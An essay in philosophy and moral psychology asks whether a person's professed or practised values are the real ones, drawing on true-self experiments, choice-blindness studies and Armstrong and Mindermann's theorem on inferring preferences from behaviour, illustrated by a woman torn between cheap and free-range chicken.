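In a study of how people judge happiness, 161 adults read about people who feel good almost every day and are satisfied with their lives. Some read about people who also behave well, such as a mother who looks after her children and old friends. Others read about people who behave badly, such as a woman who chases celebrities and drops her old friends. Readers rated the happiness of the people who behave well at 6.25 out of 7 and that of the people who behave badly at 5.21.

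Another is weakness of will. In one study, 139 adults read stories about an assassin, or similar ones about a robber. In one version, the assassin decides that he should quit, then kills again for the money. In the other, he decides that he should carry on, then has a feeling that killing is wrong and looks for other work. He goes against his own judgment in both, so by the usual definition he is weak-willed in both. But readers rated the first kind of lapse 5.73 out of 9 for weakness of will and the second only 2.74.

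The last pattern concerns blame and praise, which Newman and colleagues studied with 327 adults. Participants blamed people less for harm done on an overwhelming impulse, such as smashing a car window in anger, than for deliberate harm (7.24 against 7.93 out of 9). They praised impulsive kindness about as much as deliberate kindness (6.66 and 6.96). This pattern is the least certain of the four, because the difference between impulse's effect on blame and its effect on praise narrowly missed statistical significance.

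In all four experiments, people's ratings of the true self statistically accounted for part of the effect. This shows that the two answers are correlated, but not which one influences the other. Participants who had just said that Jim values equality may have said that his true self wants it too, to be consistent. So Newman and colleagues recruited 570 other adults, told some that a man named John was good deep down and the rest that he was evil deep down, and then gave them one of the earlier stories with John as the main character.

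Readers rated John about half a standard deviation happier living a bad life when he was described as evil deep down. They also blamed him more for impulsive harm, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the description changed their judgments of whether he valued discrimination by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with about 70 people in each group. The experiment therefore supports the true-self explanation much better for happiness than for valuing.

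The happiness result also counts against the simpler explanation that people avoid calling a bad person "happy" because the word sounds like approval. If that were the full explanation, they would not have been more willing to call an evil man happy.

### Whose idea of what is good?

If people judge someone's true self by what they themselves approve of, people with different morals should disagree about what that person's true self is. Practical Ethics' *What is my "true self"?* recounts Knobe's interest in Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who urged gay people to seek a "cure" while he struggled against his own attraction to men. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested reactions to a story about a similar conflict. In one version, a Christian feels attracted to men but believes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. In the other, a man feels a strong distaste for homosexuality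 but believes on reflection that it is perfectly acceptable.

The researchers asked whether the man's *belief* was part of his true self. Liberals tended to say yes if he accepted homosexuality and no if he condemned it, and conservatives tended to say the reverse. Neither group consistently treated either his reflective beliefs or his feelings as his true self.

The same researchers ran two studies, with 130 and 201 people, about characters who change, such as a neglectful father who becomes a loving one. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 American adults, after reviewers had approved the plan. Participants said whether each of four changes for the better and four for the worse came from the character's true self, from a "surface self" that had learned it from others, or from neither. On average, they chose the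 true self for 2.72 of the four good changes and 2.14 of the four bad ones.

The difference is real, but people still attributed just over half of the bad changes to the true self. On separate scales from 0 to 100, they rated the true self 54.9 and the surface self 47.6 for bad changes. In *The True Self*, a review of this research, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman write that we are unwilling to see other people as "bad deep down." Lee and Feldman's figures suggest the weaker claim that we see good deep down more readily than bad.

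Their other study confirmed the political difference. People rated from 1 to 9 how far a change showed a true self that had been there all along:

| Direction of the change | 414 liberals | 218 conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Toward liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Toward conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Lee and Feldman found a much larger effect than the original study did. The match between people's politics and the direction of the change explained 35% of the relevant variation in ratings, compared with 4% in the original. Liberals and conservatives disagreed most about the conservative changes, such as an atheist becoming religious, probably because the "liberal" changes included a greedy person becoming generous, which conservatives would presumably welcome too. Lee and Feldman did not repeat the study of the man whose belief and feelings conflict.

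In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues looked for the effect outside the United States. They gave the stories about good and bad changes to 119 Americans, 204 Colombians, 102 Singaporeans and 126 Russians, not counting people who failed an attention check. All four groups credited the true self with good changes more than with bad ones, and the gap did not differ reliably between countries. But Americans credited it with an average of 2.51 of the four good changes and Colombians with 1.68, so people in some countries may be less inclined to explain behavior by a true self at all. The participants outside the United States came from universities and may not be typical of their countries.

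In a further study, De Freitas and colleagues measured how much 280 Americans distrusted other people. Some participants predicted whether a character who had changed would go back to his old ways, and others judged whether the change was true to who he was. The more distrustful people were, the more they expected reformed characters to relapse. But distrust made no difference to judgments about the true self. Even the 39 most distrustful people who made these judgments rated improvements as truer to the person than deteriorations, by 5.92 to 4.10 out of 9.

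So someone who says that Maya "really" cares about chickens may not be predicting that she will ever buy a better one. A cynic could say it and still expect her to buy the cheap chicken every week.

### Reflection or impulse?

These findings also matter for the claim that people's real values are the ones they endorse. Much of that claim's appeal comes from examples like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes another unwilling addict, Sandra, and many people feel that her craving for heroin is not part of her true self. In a reversed version of the case, Sandra is viscerally averse to heroin, but her friends all use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and join in. People tend to think that this aversion *is* part of her true self, although she rejects it just as she rejected the craving.

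Knobe concludes that people exclude Sandra's craving for heroin from her true self because heroin is bad, not because she wishes she didn't want it. To find out whether endorsing a desire matters in itself, he says, we need a case where neither desire seems better than the other. He imagines Sandra as a student who keeps staying up at night to read about one subject, but always concludes on reflection that she should concentrate on another. According to Knobe, most people think her unreflective desire to read about the first subject comes more from her true self.

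He gives no figures for this, and the case may not be as neutral as he intends. Sandra's late nights suggest that she loves the first subject, but nothing in the story suggests that she would enjoy the second. Readers could be responding to that difference rather than applying a general rule that impulses are more real than reflection.

*The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports four experiments, with a total of 3,399 American adults, on whether people think deliberation or gut impulse reveals someone's authentic preference. Neither did in every case, and the answers varied predictably depending on whether the situation raised a question about what someone ought to do. The more strongly participants believed in a good true self, the more closely their answers followed this pattern. Telling participants something different about a person's true self also changed what they thought that person authentically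 preferred. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the small result for valuing in the experiment with John.

Frankfurt and Watson could reply that they were trying to improve on ordinary thinking, not describe it. But then they can't use our reaction to the unwilling addict as evidence for their theories unless they show that we would react the same way if we thought his craving harmless.

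The same problem arises with Maya. A reader who dislikes factory farming may find it obvious that she really values animals, and may think they are judging by her endorsement of animal welfare. To check, the reader could imagine her opposite, Nora, who says that chickens don't matter and that paying extra for them is sentimental, yet keeps buying free-range and wishes she could stop. If the reader trusts Maya's words but Nora's purchases as evidence of what each values, the reader is probably going by what is good for chickens. Someone who trusts words in both cases, or purchases in both, is at least judging both women by the same kind of evidence about them.

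Maya's housemate should try this before he spends her money because he thinks he knows what she really values. He is a vegan, so he would like his view of her values to be true. Asking Maya wouldn't solve the problem, because Strohminger and colleagues report that people also see their own true selves as good.

### A bias, or part of what the word means?

Moral approval may simply distort people's judgments of what someone values. What Jim values seems to be a fact about his mind, separate from whether equality is good. Practical Ethics argues that any plausible idea of a true self must allow for someone who is, deep down, a racist or a psychopath. If the ordinary idea rules this out, it reflects the observer more than the person being judged.

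In *Lovers of the Good*, a reply to an early draft of Knobe and Roedder's paper, Kauppinen (2006) also treats valuing as purely psychological, but he does not think readers are being foolish. The stories leave a lot out about Jim, and the details they give about him are inconsistent. To make sense of him, readers fill in the rest so that he seems as reasonable as possible by their own standards. They may suppose that the second Jim has got to know people of other races and has seen, without being able to say so, that they matter as much as he does. The readers' moral views then serve as evidence about his mind, because most people who deal with others face to face come to see this. Kauppinen adds that we have no trouble attributing terrible values to Hitler, since in his case the evidence supports it.

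Knobe and Roedder thought instead that the concept of valuing is partly moral. As Kauppinen describes their view, several things count toward valuing something, including believing that it is good, being moved to promote it, feeling guilty about not doing so, and wanting to want it. None of these is necessary or sufficient. Whether the thing really is good also counts, and can decide whether a person values it when the others conflict.

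If Kauppinen is right, Maya's housemate and her father can settle their disagreement by learning more about her. If Knobe and Roedder are right, the two men could agree about everything in her mind and still disagree about what she values, because the housemate thinks sparing chickens is more important and her father thinks saving money is. The housemate could then be right, by his own standards, that she really values the chickens, but this would give her father no reason to agree unless he already shared those standards.

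The true-self explanation fits Kauppinen's view at least as well as it fits Knobe and Roedder's. Newman and colleagues say that readers' moral judgments change what they think is going on in Jim's mind. If so, "values" could still be a purely psychological word, and morality would affect how people use it only because they assume that everyone is drawn to the good.

One way to decide between these views would be to use a story that leaves readers less to fill in. It could say that the second Jim has never cared about anyone of another race, and that his pull toward equality is only a habit left over from a strict school. If Kauppinen is right, readers should stop saying that he values equality. If many still say it, the goodness of equality seems to affect their answers in its own right. The experiment with John is the closest to such a test so far. Readers accepted that he was evil, yet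 were hardly more willing to say that he valued discrimination. Knobe and Roedder would expect this result, but the groups were small, and the description of John as evil did not mention race.

Researchers could also ask readers to predict, for example, how each Jim would vote in a secret ballot on equal rights. Readers who think the second Jim has a hidden concern for other races should expect it to affect his vote. If they say he values equality but predict that he will vote like any other racist, they are probably not using "values" just to describe his psychology.

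A third test would be to show both stories to the same people and point out that Jim's conflict has the same structure in each. Some might decide they had made a mistake and change one answer, as people often do when they notice that their choices are circular. That would suggest a bias. Others might keep both answers and explain that equality is worth valuing and discrimination isn't. If most people did that even after learning everything about both Jims, it would be hard to argue that they had misapplied their own concept.

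## Is there always a fact about which value is the real one?

Maya's housemate and her father might compare everything they know about her and still disagree about what she really values. One of them could be right without being able to prove it. The skeptic thinks that in cases like hers there may be no fact about who is right. People have argued for this by saying that any behavior fits many sets of values, that valuing has borderline cases, and that people make up their values when someone asks. An argument supports the skeptic only if it shows that there is no fact about the answer (indeterminacy), and not just that the evidence fits several answers (underdetermination), since one of those answers could still be true.

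### Any behavior fits any values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a computer could work out what people want from what they do. Programs that attempt this usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people make the same mistakes repeatedly, so the program has to work out both what they want and how badly they pursue it.

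Armstrong and Mindermann model a person using three mathematical objects. The policy, π, gives the person's action in every possible situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, according to how much the person values it. The planner, p, is whatever turns those values into behavior, including the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behavior if the planner turns that reward function into the person's policy, written p(R) = π.

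An observer who knows a person's whole policy can predict everything the person will do, so further watching cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. Maya's behavior therefore cannot rule out any set of values unless we assume something about her planner.

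Here are three explanations of what she does at the till, with invented scores:

| Explanation | Cheap chicken | Free-range chicken | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and price-minded | 0.6 | 0.2 | Takes the higher score |
| Caring and weak-willed | 0.2 | 0.6 | Takes whatever saves money now |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −0.6 | −0.2 | Takes the lower score |

All three Mayas buy the cheap chicken. The anti-rational Maya is the price-minded one with every score reversed. She hates saving money, and she always does what she most dislikes. Since she also wears a warm coat and spends her evenings with her children, she must hate warmth and her children's company.

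If Maya orders free-range chicken a week ahead, the weak-willed explanation still fits, because the temptation is weaker at a distance. The price-minded explanation needs a small extra assumption, perhaps that losing £3 bothers her less when it comes out of next week's money. The same assumption with the signs reversed makes the anti-rational explanation fit too.

Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out some silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Since those two are enough to calculate the policy, they can't be much simpler than the policy. Some silly explanations come close to that minimum, because a programmer who already had Maya's policy could write them with a few extra lines. In one, Maya values nothing and her planner just produces her policy. In another,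 every action she takes scores 1, every other action scores 0, and she always chooses the highest-scoring action, so she is perfectly rational and values exactly what she does.

Simplicity also can't separate a sensible explanation from one that reverses both the scores and the planner. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same, and they hardly lengthen the program. If Maya's behavior can be explained by saying she cares about chickens, it can be explained almost as simply by saying she wants them to suffer and her planner acts on the opposite of what she wants.

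Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are *more* complex than the silly ones, because a sensible explanation has to describe a person's biases in great detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But even if a sensible explanation were as simple as any other, simplicity would be no reason to prefer it to its mirror image.

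Maya can't settle the matter by telling us what she values, because her policy includes what she says, so "I care about chickens" is more behavior to explain. The caring Maya says it to report her values. The price-minded Maya says it to win her housemate's good opinion without spending anything. The anti-rational Maya hates to be thought kind, and says it because she acts against her own values. To use Maya's words as evidence, we have to assume something about when people speak sincerely, such as that they are more honest with a friend at home than in a public debate. That assumption is reasonable, but we can't confirm it by asking her whether she is sincere, because her answer would also be behavior to explain.

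Philosophers had already met a similar problem in interpreting language. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson considered how to interpret someone whose language we don't know. If a man says "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby, the words probably mean that it is raining, but only if he believes that it is. So the interpreter has to work out what the man means and what he believes at the same time. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right.

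David Lewis published a paper with the same title a year later. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked what would then determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Among other things, Lewis required an interpretation to make Karl largely rational, to give him roughly the beliefs and desires one would expect of someone with his history, and to have him normally speak truthfully.

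These requirements rule out the anti-rational Maya. Davidson and Lewis thought they were part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, not just rules of thumb. On that view, if Maya spent her whole life avoiding everything she supposedly wanted, it would be wrong to say she wanted those things.

Choosing between the price-minded Maya and the weak-willed one is harder because the requirements conflict. The price-minded explanation makes her actions more rational, while the weak-willed one makes her words more truthful. Lewis was confident that only one interpretation could meet all the requirements perfectly. If two did, he would conclude that we had missed a requirement. Davidson accepted that several interpretations might remain, but thought this was as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But the choice would matter to Maya's housemate, who would buy a different chicken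 depending on which explanation he accepted.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows why their theorem establishes only that behavior underdetermines values. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats it. She stays in. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. Her decision is the same either way, but anyone who could follow her reasoning would see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's confidence. Maya may likewise differ internally from someone who behaves exactly as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this difference would be hard to read from a brain, because we would have to know what its parts stood for.

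They compare their result to David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison seems strained, because what Maya values is itself a fact about her, even if no one can infer it from her behavior. The theorem would support the skeptic only if valuing were nothing more than behavior.

The question still matters to anyone who wants to help. Armstrong and Mindermann use earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that a helper who assumes nothing about the planner has no safe option. Whatever the helper does, there is some possible set of values under which the loss would be at least half the worst that any helper could cause.

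### Half valuing something

Even if we could examine Maya's mind directly, we would have to know what counts as valuing something. Jahn and Beck distinguish two accounts. On the surface account, to value something is to have enough of the dispositions characteristic of valuing it, such as dispositions to act in certain ways, feel certain emotions, and give it weight in decisions. On the layer account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. That state normally causes the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but not what valuing consists of.

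The two accounts give different answers as Barak's depression develops:

| Barak's condition | Surface account | Layer account |
|---|---|---|
| He works through tensions with Abby and takes her needs seriously | He values the partnership | He values it, and his conduct is evidence of this |
| He often forgets her needs but still tries to talk things through | Unclear | He probably values it, since his words and some of his conduct suggest so |
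| He has almost none of the dispositions left but sincerely says he values the partnership | He does not value it | He may well value it, since his word is evidence |

In the middle period, people who accept the surface account can disagree about how many dispositions are enough and whether valuing is all or nothing. If valuing comes in degrees, they need only say that Barak values the partnership less than he did.

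Someone might object that depressed Barak still has the dispositions, and that his illness only stops them from showing. If a drug lifted his depression, his old concern for Abby might return the same day. Jahn and Beck reply that a disposition to consider Abby's needs differs from a disposition to consider them *when not depressed*. Barak has lost the first, even if he keeps the second. They admit that people who accept the surface account can disagree about which of these dispositions matters for valuing. Maya's case raises the same difficulty, since she is disposed to choose free-range chicken when she orders ahead but not at the till.

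The surface account is modeled on Schwitzgebel's account of belief, which holds that to believe something is to fit, closely enough and in the right respects, the stereotype of a person who believes it. The teacher who underrates the girls in her math class fits only part of the stereotype, so she half believes what she professes. There may be no yes or no answer to whether she believes it, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald, even though we can see every hair on his head.

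Schwitzgebel also has a practical reason for his view. He thinks that when we ask what people believe, we should mainly want to know how they will act when it matters. If the teacher could establish that she believes in equality just by sincerely saying so, she would have an easy excuse not to examine how she treats her students, which on his view she must do before she can be sure. His opponents reply that two stored beliefs would explain the conflict, whereas a list of her dispositions only describes it. But their explanation requires her mind to contain separate systems with access to different beliefs, and Schwitzgebel doubts that the evidence supports this.

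Maya may half value the welfare of chickens. Suppose she feels guilty, argues with friends about meat and votes to ban cages, but gives the birds' welfare almost no weight when she shops. On the surface account, there may be no further fact about whether she values their welfare. This would be a mild indeterminacy, because nothing about her is hidden. On the layer account, she either has the inner state or lacks it, and if we can't tell which, the problem is underdetermination.

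The skeptic therefore needs the surface account. Jahn and Beck point out that choosing it for practical reasons can have an odd consequence. A woman might adopt it because it encourages people to examine themselves honestly, then apply it to herself and discover that she only says she values honest self-examination.

Even on the surface account, only borderline cases are indeterminate. Barak clearly valued his partnership before his troubles began. If Maya had none of the other dispositions, she would clearly not value the welfare of chickens, whatever she professed.

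Maya might also clearly value both the birds and the money without there being any fact about which she values more. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Neither option seemed better to him, and knowing exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him would not have made the choice easy. A slightly larger contribution to the war would not have made it easy either, as it would have if the options were equal. Wang reports that most philosophers who study such cases think there is no hidden answer, though a minority think there is one that we can't find. If the majority is right, and "real value" means the one that matters more, then a person can have two definite values without either being the real one. As with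 Thoma's imprecise preferences, many other comparisons would still have definite answers.

### Defending an answer you never gave

The layer account assumes that a person like Maya has a lasting inner state that her words describe. Experiments on "choice blindness" cast doubt on this assumption. Researchers secretly switch a person's answer and see whether the person notices.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and gave them a two-page survey on a clipboard. Participants rated their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled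 off a slip of paper with some of the statements on it. This exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed, so "forbidden" had become "permitted," while the ratings stayed the same.

The researchers then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two now expressed the opposite of what the participant had said a few minutes earlier. To prevent misreading, the researchers summed up each answer with a question such as "So you do agree that…?"

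Participants noticed only about 41% of the reversals at the time, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three raters read transcripts of the participants' explanations without knowing their original answers. By their ratings, 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. Some of these opinions were strong. The average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed 31% of the reversals of their most extreme ratings.

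*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people's political attitudes changed after they had accepted false feedback about their own answers. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the changes were still there about a week later, and they were clearest in people who had been free to explain the false answers at length.

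If Maya could be led to defend factory farming within minutes of condemning it, she may have had no view until someone asked, or she may have had one and accepted a switched answer for another reason. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that participants corrected only 12% of the switched political answers in an experiment that used a magic trick on paper, but 41% in another experiment. Almost nobody expects the answers on a paper survey to change, so participants in the first experiment could reasonably infer that the answers in front of them were either their true opinions or several large mistakes of their own. Accepting the answers would then show that people rely on outside evidence about their own minds, not that they had no opinions before.

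Some people notice the switch and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 64 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs, or the more attractive of two faces. In 8 of 30 rounds, a computer showed them the picture they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out a little over half of the switches. Afterwards, they correctly identified 83% of the unreported photograph switches and 29% of the unreported face switches. Overall, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the switches they did not report. Participants' pupils widened when they saw a switched picture, whether or not they said anything. Some who kept quiet thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the switches were part of the experiment.

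This weakens the case for blindness but doesn't remove it. Picking out a switched picture later is only indirect evidence of having noticed it at the time, and choosing a photograph is very different from taking a moral position. Hall and colleagues also told participants that they could take their time and that nobody would judge their opinions, and asked them afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. If the same 65.5% had applied to the moral survey, people would still have truly missed nearly a fifth of the reversals.

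Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that an attitude is unreal if its owner will defend the opposite, because that would imply that half the Swedish population had no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Their data also suggest that people had some attitude before anyone asked, since they noticed more reversals when their original ratings were stronger. This is not conclusive, because reversing a stronger rating moves it further along the scale, which may make the change easier to notice. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the missed reversals concerned views like Maya's about chickens, which she has argued for among friends for years, and how many concerned questions that people had hardly thought about.

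### Anna Karenina's motives

In *The Mind is Flat* (2018), the behavioral scientist Nick Chater draws a much more radical conclusion from research on perception, emotion and choice. He thinks that the brain improvises our thoughts and motives from moment to moment, and that nobody has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires. We can discuss why Tolstoy's Anna Karenina threw herself under a train, but there are no facts about her motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater argues that if a real Anna had survived, she could have explained her motives just as fluently, but she would have been inventing the explanations, as readers do.

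If he is right, the skeptic has a case for saying there is no fact about which value is the real one. Before anyone asked Maya why she bought the chicken, she would have had no inner motive to report, just as a character in Tolstoy has none for a reader to discover.

But people's ability to invent explanations doesn't show that they invent every explanation they give. Unlike the fictional Anna, Maya also has a brain that causes what she does next, and it has changed over years of arguments, dinners and shopping. In a review of the book, also titled *The Mind Is Flat*, Tristan Bekinschtein (2018) likes the idea that we improvise but objects to the claim that we have no desires, motives or fears.

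Chater argues that people don't behave at random because the brain tries to keep each new thought and action consistent with earlier ones, as a judge decides a new case by looking at previous cases. People try to stay "in character." Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, are sympathetic to his attack on hidden motives, but they object that this explanation brings depth back into the mind. Chater compares thoughts to drops of water that deepen the channels they flow through, and he accepts that complex unconscious activity in the brain produces conscious experience.

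If Maya's past reliably leads her to object to cages and to feel bad about battery hens, she has a lasting pattern of dispositions. On the surface account, that may be enough for her to value chickens' welfare. Chater's argument therefore does much more damage to the layer account, which needs an inner state, than to the claim that people have values. Strandberg and colleagues likewise conclude from the experiments on politics that what people express can be stable in everyday life and still change when they start arguing for a position.

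Even if people improvise from their past, their values might still be indeterminate when that past is mixed. Maya has two sets of precedents, one from what she says in conversations and how she votes, and the other from what she buys at the meat counter. If she has to choose food for a school fair, and the situation resembles both, there may be no fact about which set she will follow, or should follow to stay in character, until she decides.

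Regret is harder to explain as an invention. If Maya made up whatever explanation suited the moment, she could easily excuse buying the cheap chicken. Instead she keeps feeling sorry about it even when nobody has asked, and she never regrets buying the better one. Chater could reply that each pang of regret is another improvisation. But improvisations that always go in the same direction need a cause, which could plausibly be a lasting concern for chickens or a lasting wish to be the sort of person who cares.

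Researchers could examine this by combining the two kinds of evidence. They could switch Maya's answer so that she found herself defending factory farms, then record how she felt after her next few shopping trips. If her regret disappeared, it had probably depended on what she thought she believed. If it continued while she defended the opposite view, her concern would not depend on what she professed.

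### Good guesses about other people

We understand each other far better than the skeptic's arguments might suggest. Maya's friends know what would upset her, when she is joking, and which promises she will keep. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how this is possible, given that their theorem applies to human observers as well as to computers. They answer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

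The friends' success in predicting Maya is good evidence that people have lasting patterns, since nobody could predict her if she changed completely every day. It is weaker evidence that her friends are right about her values. The price-minded, weak-willed and anti-rational explanations all predict the same purchases, so a correct prediction does not support one over the others.

People also seem to share too few assumptions to settle disputed cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. Liberals and conservatives likewise disagreed in the true-self studies. Nearly everyone would reject the anti-rational Maya, but her housemate and her father could share all the assumptions needed to reject that version and still disagree about the other two.

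Armstrong's weather analogy helps explain why this disagreement seldom troubles us. In an imaginary town with only bright sunshine and snowstorms, air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature always change together, so the townspeople can use any one of them to tell what the weather is like. If the climate becomes more varied, they may get a cold day with a clear sky, or a warm one with a gale. The instruments still work, but their readings no longer agree, and asking which of them shows the "real" weather doesn't help.

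What people choose, what they say, what they regret and what they endorse on reflection tend to go together in everyday life. A person who regrets something usually says so and tries not to do it again. There are exceptions, such as the 1919 Chicago White Sox baseball players who were trying to lose, but most of us recognize many of them and know which evidence to ignore. Armstrong worries that a powerful AI could move people into conditions so unfamiliar that these measures would disagree and we would no longer know which to trust. He thinks we would then need a theory of what values are, because we couldn't use any single measure to work out which of the others had gone wrong.

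If breeders produced chickens that could not suffer, and farms kept them in the same cages, Maya might still say that nobody should buy factory-farmed meat but no longer feel sorry when she bought it. We might not be able to tell from her past behavior whether she had valued an end to suffering all along or a natural life for the birds, because every farm she knew of had made the birds suffer and denied them a natural life. And if she had never had any reason to distinguish the two, there may have been no fact about which one she valued.

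## Can professed and practiced values both be part of what someone values?

Even if there is no fact about whether Maya values chickens more than money, she may value both. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Valuing something has several components. The person judges it good, wants to act for its sake, feels emotions about it, and gives it attention and weight when making decisions.
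2. A professed value can have some of these components without governing what the person chooses.
3. A practiced value can have others without the person endorsing it.
4. No single component decides whether a person values something.
5. Therefore, a full account of what the person values includes both.

The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that a person with only some of the components can still value something, at least partly. If valuing something required every component, no component would be special, because each would be equally necessary. But someone with half the components for chickens and the other half for saving money would then value neither. Philosophers disagree about this further premise more than about the other four.

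### Testing the premises

The usual source for the first premise is Scheffler's four-part account of valuing in "Valuing" (2010). Svavarsdóttir (2020) thinks people who value something are also disposed to notice it and whatever they believe is related to it. If Maya always notices trucks carrying live birds, that is some evidence that she values the birds' welfare, even though she hasn't decided anything.

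Scheffler does not supply the missing premise, because he thinks that valuing something for its own sake requires all four of his elements. He requires Maya to treat the birds' suffering as a reason when she decides what to buy, but he allows other reasons to outweigh it. If she hesitates at the till because of the birds and then buys the cheap chicken, she may have all four elements. If she never thinks of the birds in the shop, she probably lacks one.

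Rossi and colleagues would reject the first premise, since they think that valuing something is having a sentiment about it, which philosophers usually understand as a lasting tendency to feel various emotions about that thing. Their view could still support the conclusion, because people have many sentiments at once. Maya may feel compassion for chickens and also take pride in being thrifty. But if she buys the cheap chicken out of habit and feels nothing about the saving, her purchases wouldn't show that she values thrift. Someone who accepts the layer account, on which valuing is a single inner state, could likewise reject the first premise and still say that Maya values both things, because she has two such states.

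The second premise is true, but a professed value can have too few of the components to be part of what someone values. If Maya had only read that factory farming is wrong and agreed, she would be in the same position as Callard with opera. Her regret and her arguments with friends suggest that she does more than agree.

To test the third premise, we need to know what exactly Maya values in practice. Kubala suggests that if we value something only for what it provides, we would give it up without any sense of loss once we could get the same benefit elsewhere. Suppose the free-range chicken drops to the price of the factory-farmed one and Maya switches at once, without missing anything. Then she valued the £3, and probably what she could do with it, but never factory-farmed chicken for its own sake.

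The £3 can still matter a lot to Maya. *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) gives the example of Candace, who loses a ring that belonged to her partner's grandmother. Candace values the ring only for her partner's sake, but no other ring could replace it. If Maya is saving £3 a week for her daughter's school trip, she values the money for the sake of the trip, and she may care about the trip as deeply as anything.

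This makes Maya's conflict less strange. She endorses both the chickens' welfare and thrift, but she puts thrift first more often than she thinks she should. The third premise is hardly needed in her case, because she endorses thrift, her practiced value, in moderation.

The premise is harder to defend when people wish they didn't care about something. Callard says that we can have strong feelings about something and be disposed to protect it, while thinking badly of it and wishing we didn't care. She doesn't call this valuing, because she thinks a person who values something approves of being attached to it. Kubala's counterexamples don't quite cover these cases. His viewer of trashy television thinks the show has no value, but doesn't think it harmful, and sees nothing wrong with being sad when the network cancels it. By either philosopher's standard, the unwilling addict doesn't value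 the drug. So when people's words and deeds conflict, their professed and practiced values are both part of what they value in some cases but not in others.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (1999) defended something close to the fourth premise in *Praise, blame and the whole self*. Many earlier philosophers had identified a person's "real self" with reason or with higher-order desires, and held people responsible only for actions that came from it. Arpaly and Schroeder replied that no one part of the mind has this special status. They argued that how much we should praise or blame someone for an action depends on how well the motives behind it are integrated into the person's whole personality. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. An appetite can meet this standard as easily as a reasoned judgment can.

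Chandra Sripada's theory gives more direct support to including both. As Rudy-Hiller explains in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Sripada thinks a person's self consists of the things they care about. Someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, is committed to keeping that desire if it fades, tends to judge the thing good, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. Sripada calls the self a "mosaic" because these cares can openly conflict, and he thinks an action can express only a small part of it. Maya's vote to ban cages could express one part and her savings for the school trip another.

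But on Arpaly and Schroeder's view, if Maya's concern for chickens and her thrift are both deep and keep conflicting, each is less well integrated than it would be without the other. Neither her purchases nor her principles then represent her as fully as they would if she had no such conflict. We would have to say that both values are hers but that she holds neither wholeheartedly.

### How much must the parts fit together?

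The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, who thinks a life goes well when people fulfill their values over time, comes closest to providing the missing premise. Her *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* describes valuing as a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations toward something that a person considers relevant to how their life is going. A woman who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys that time, is disappointed to miss a ballet recital, and considers how well she is doing as a parent when she thinks about her life. Tiberius says that values in their fullest sense include emotion, motivation and judgment, but that these sometimes don't match. This implies that something can be a value in a less than full sense, and Maya's concern for chickens could be an example.

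Still, it is not always clear what the mismatch shows. A review of Tiberius's book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) finds two answers in it. Someone who judges a thing valuable but hardly wants it and hardly regrets losing it may not fully value it. Or she may value it fully but have trouble living up to it, because people pursue their aims more successfully when their feelings agree with their judgments. The reviewer imagines an ascetic with unruly feelings who follows his principles by strength of will. He seems to value what he judges to be good, even though his emotions never come to match his judgment.

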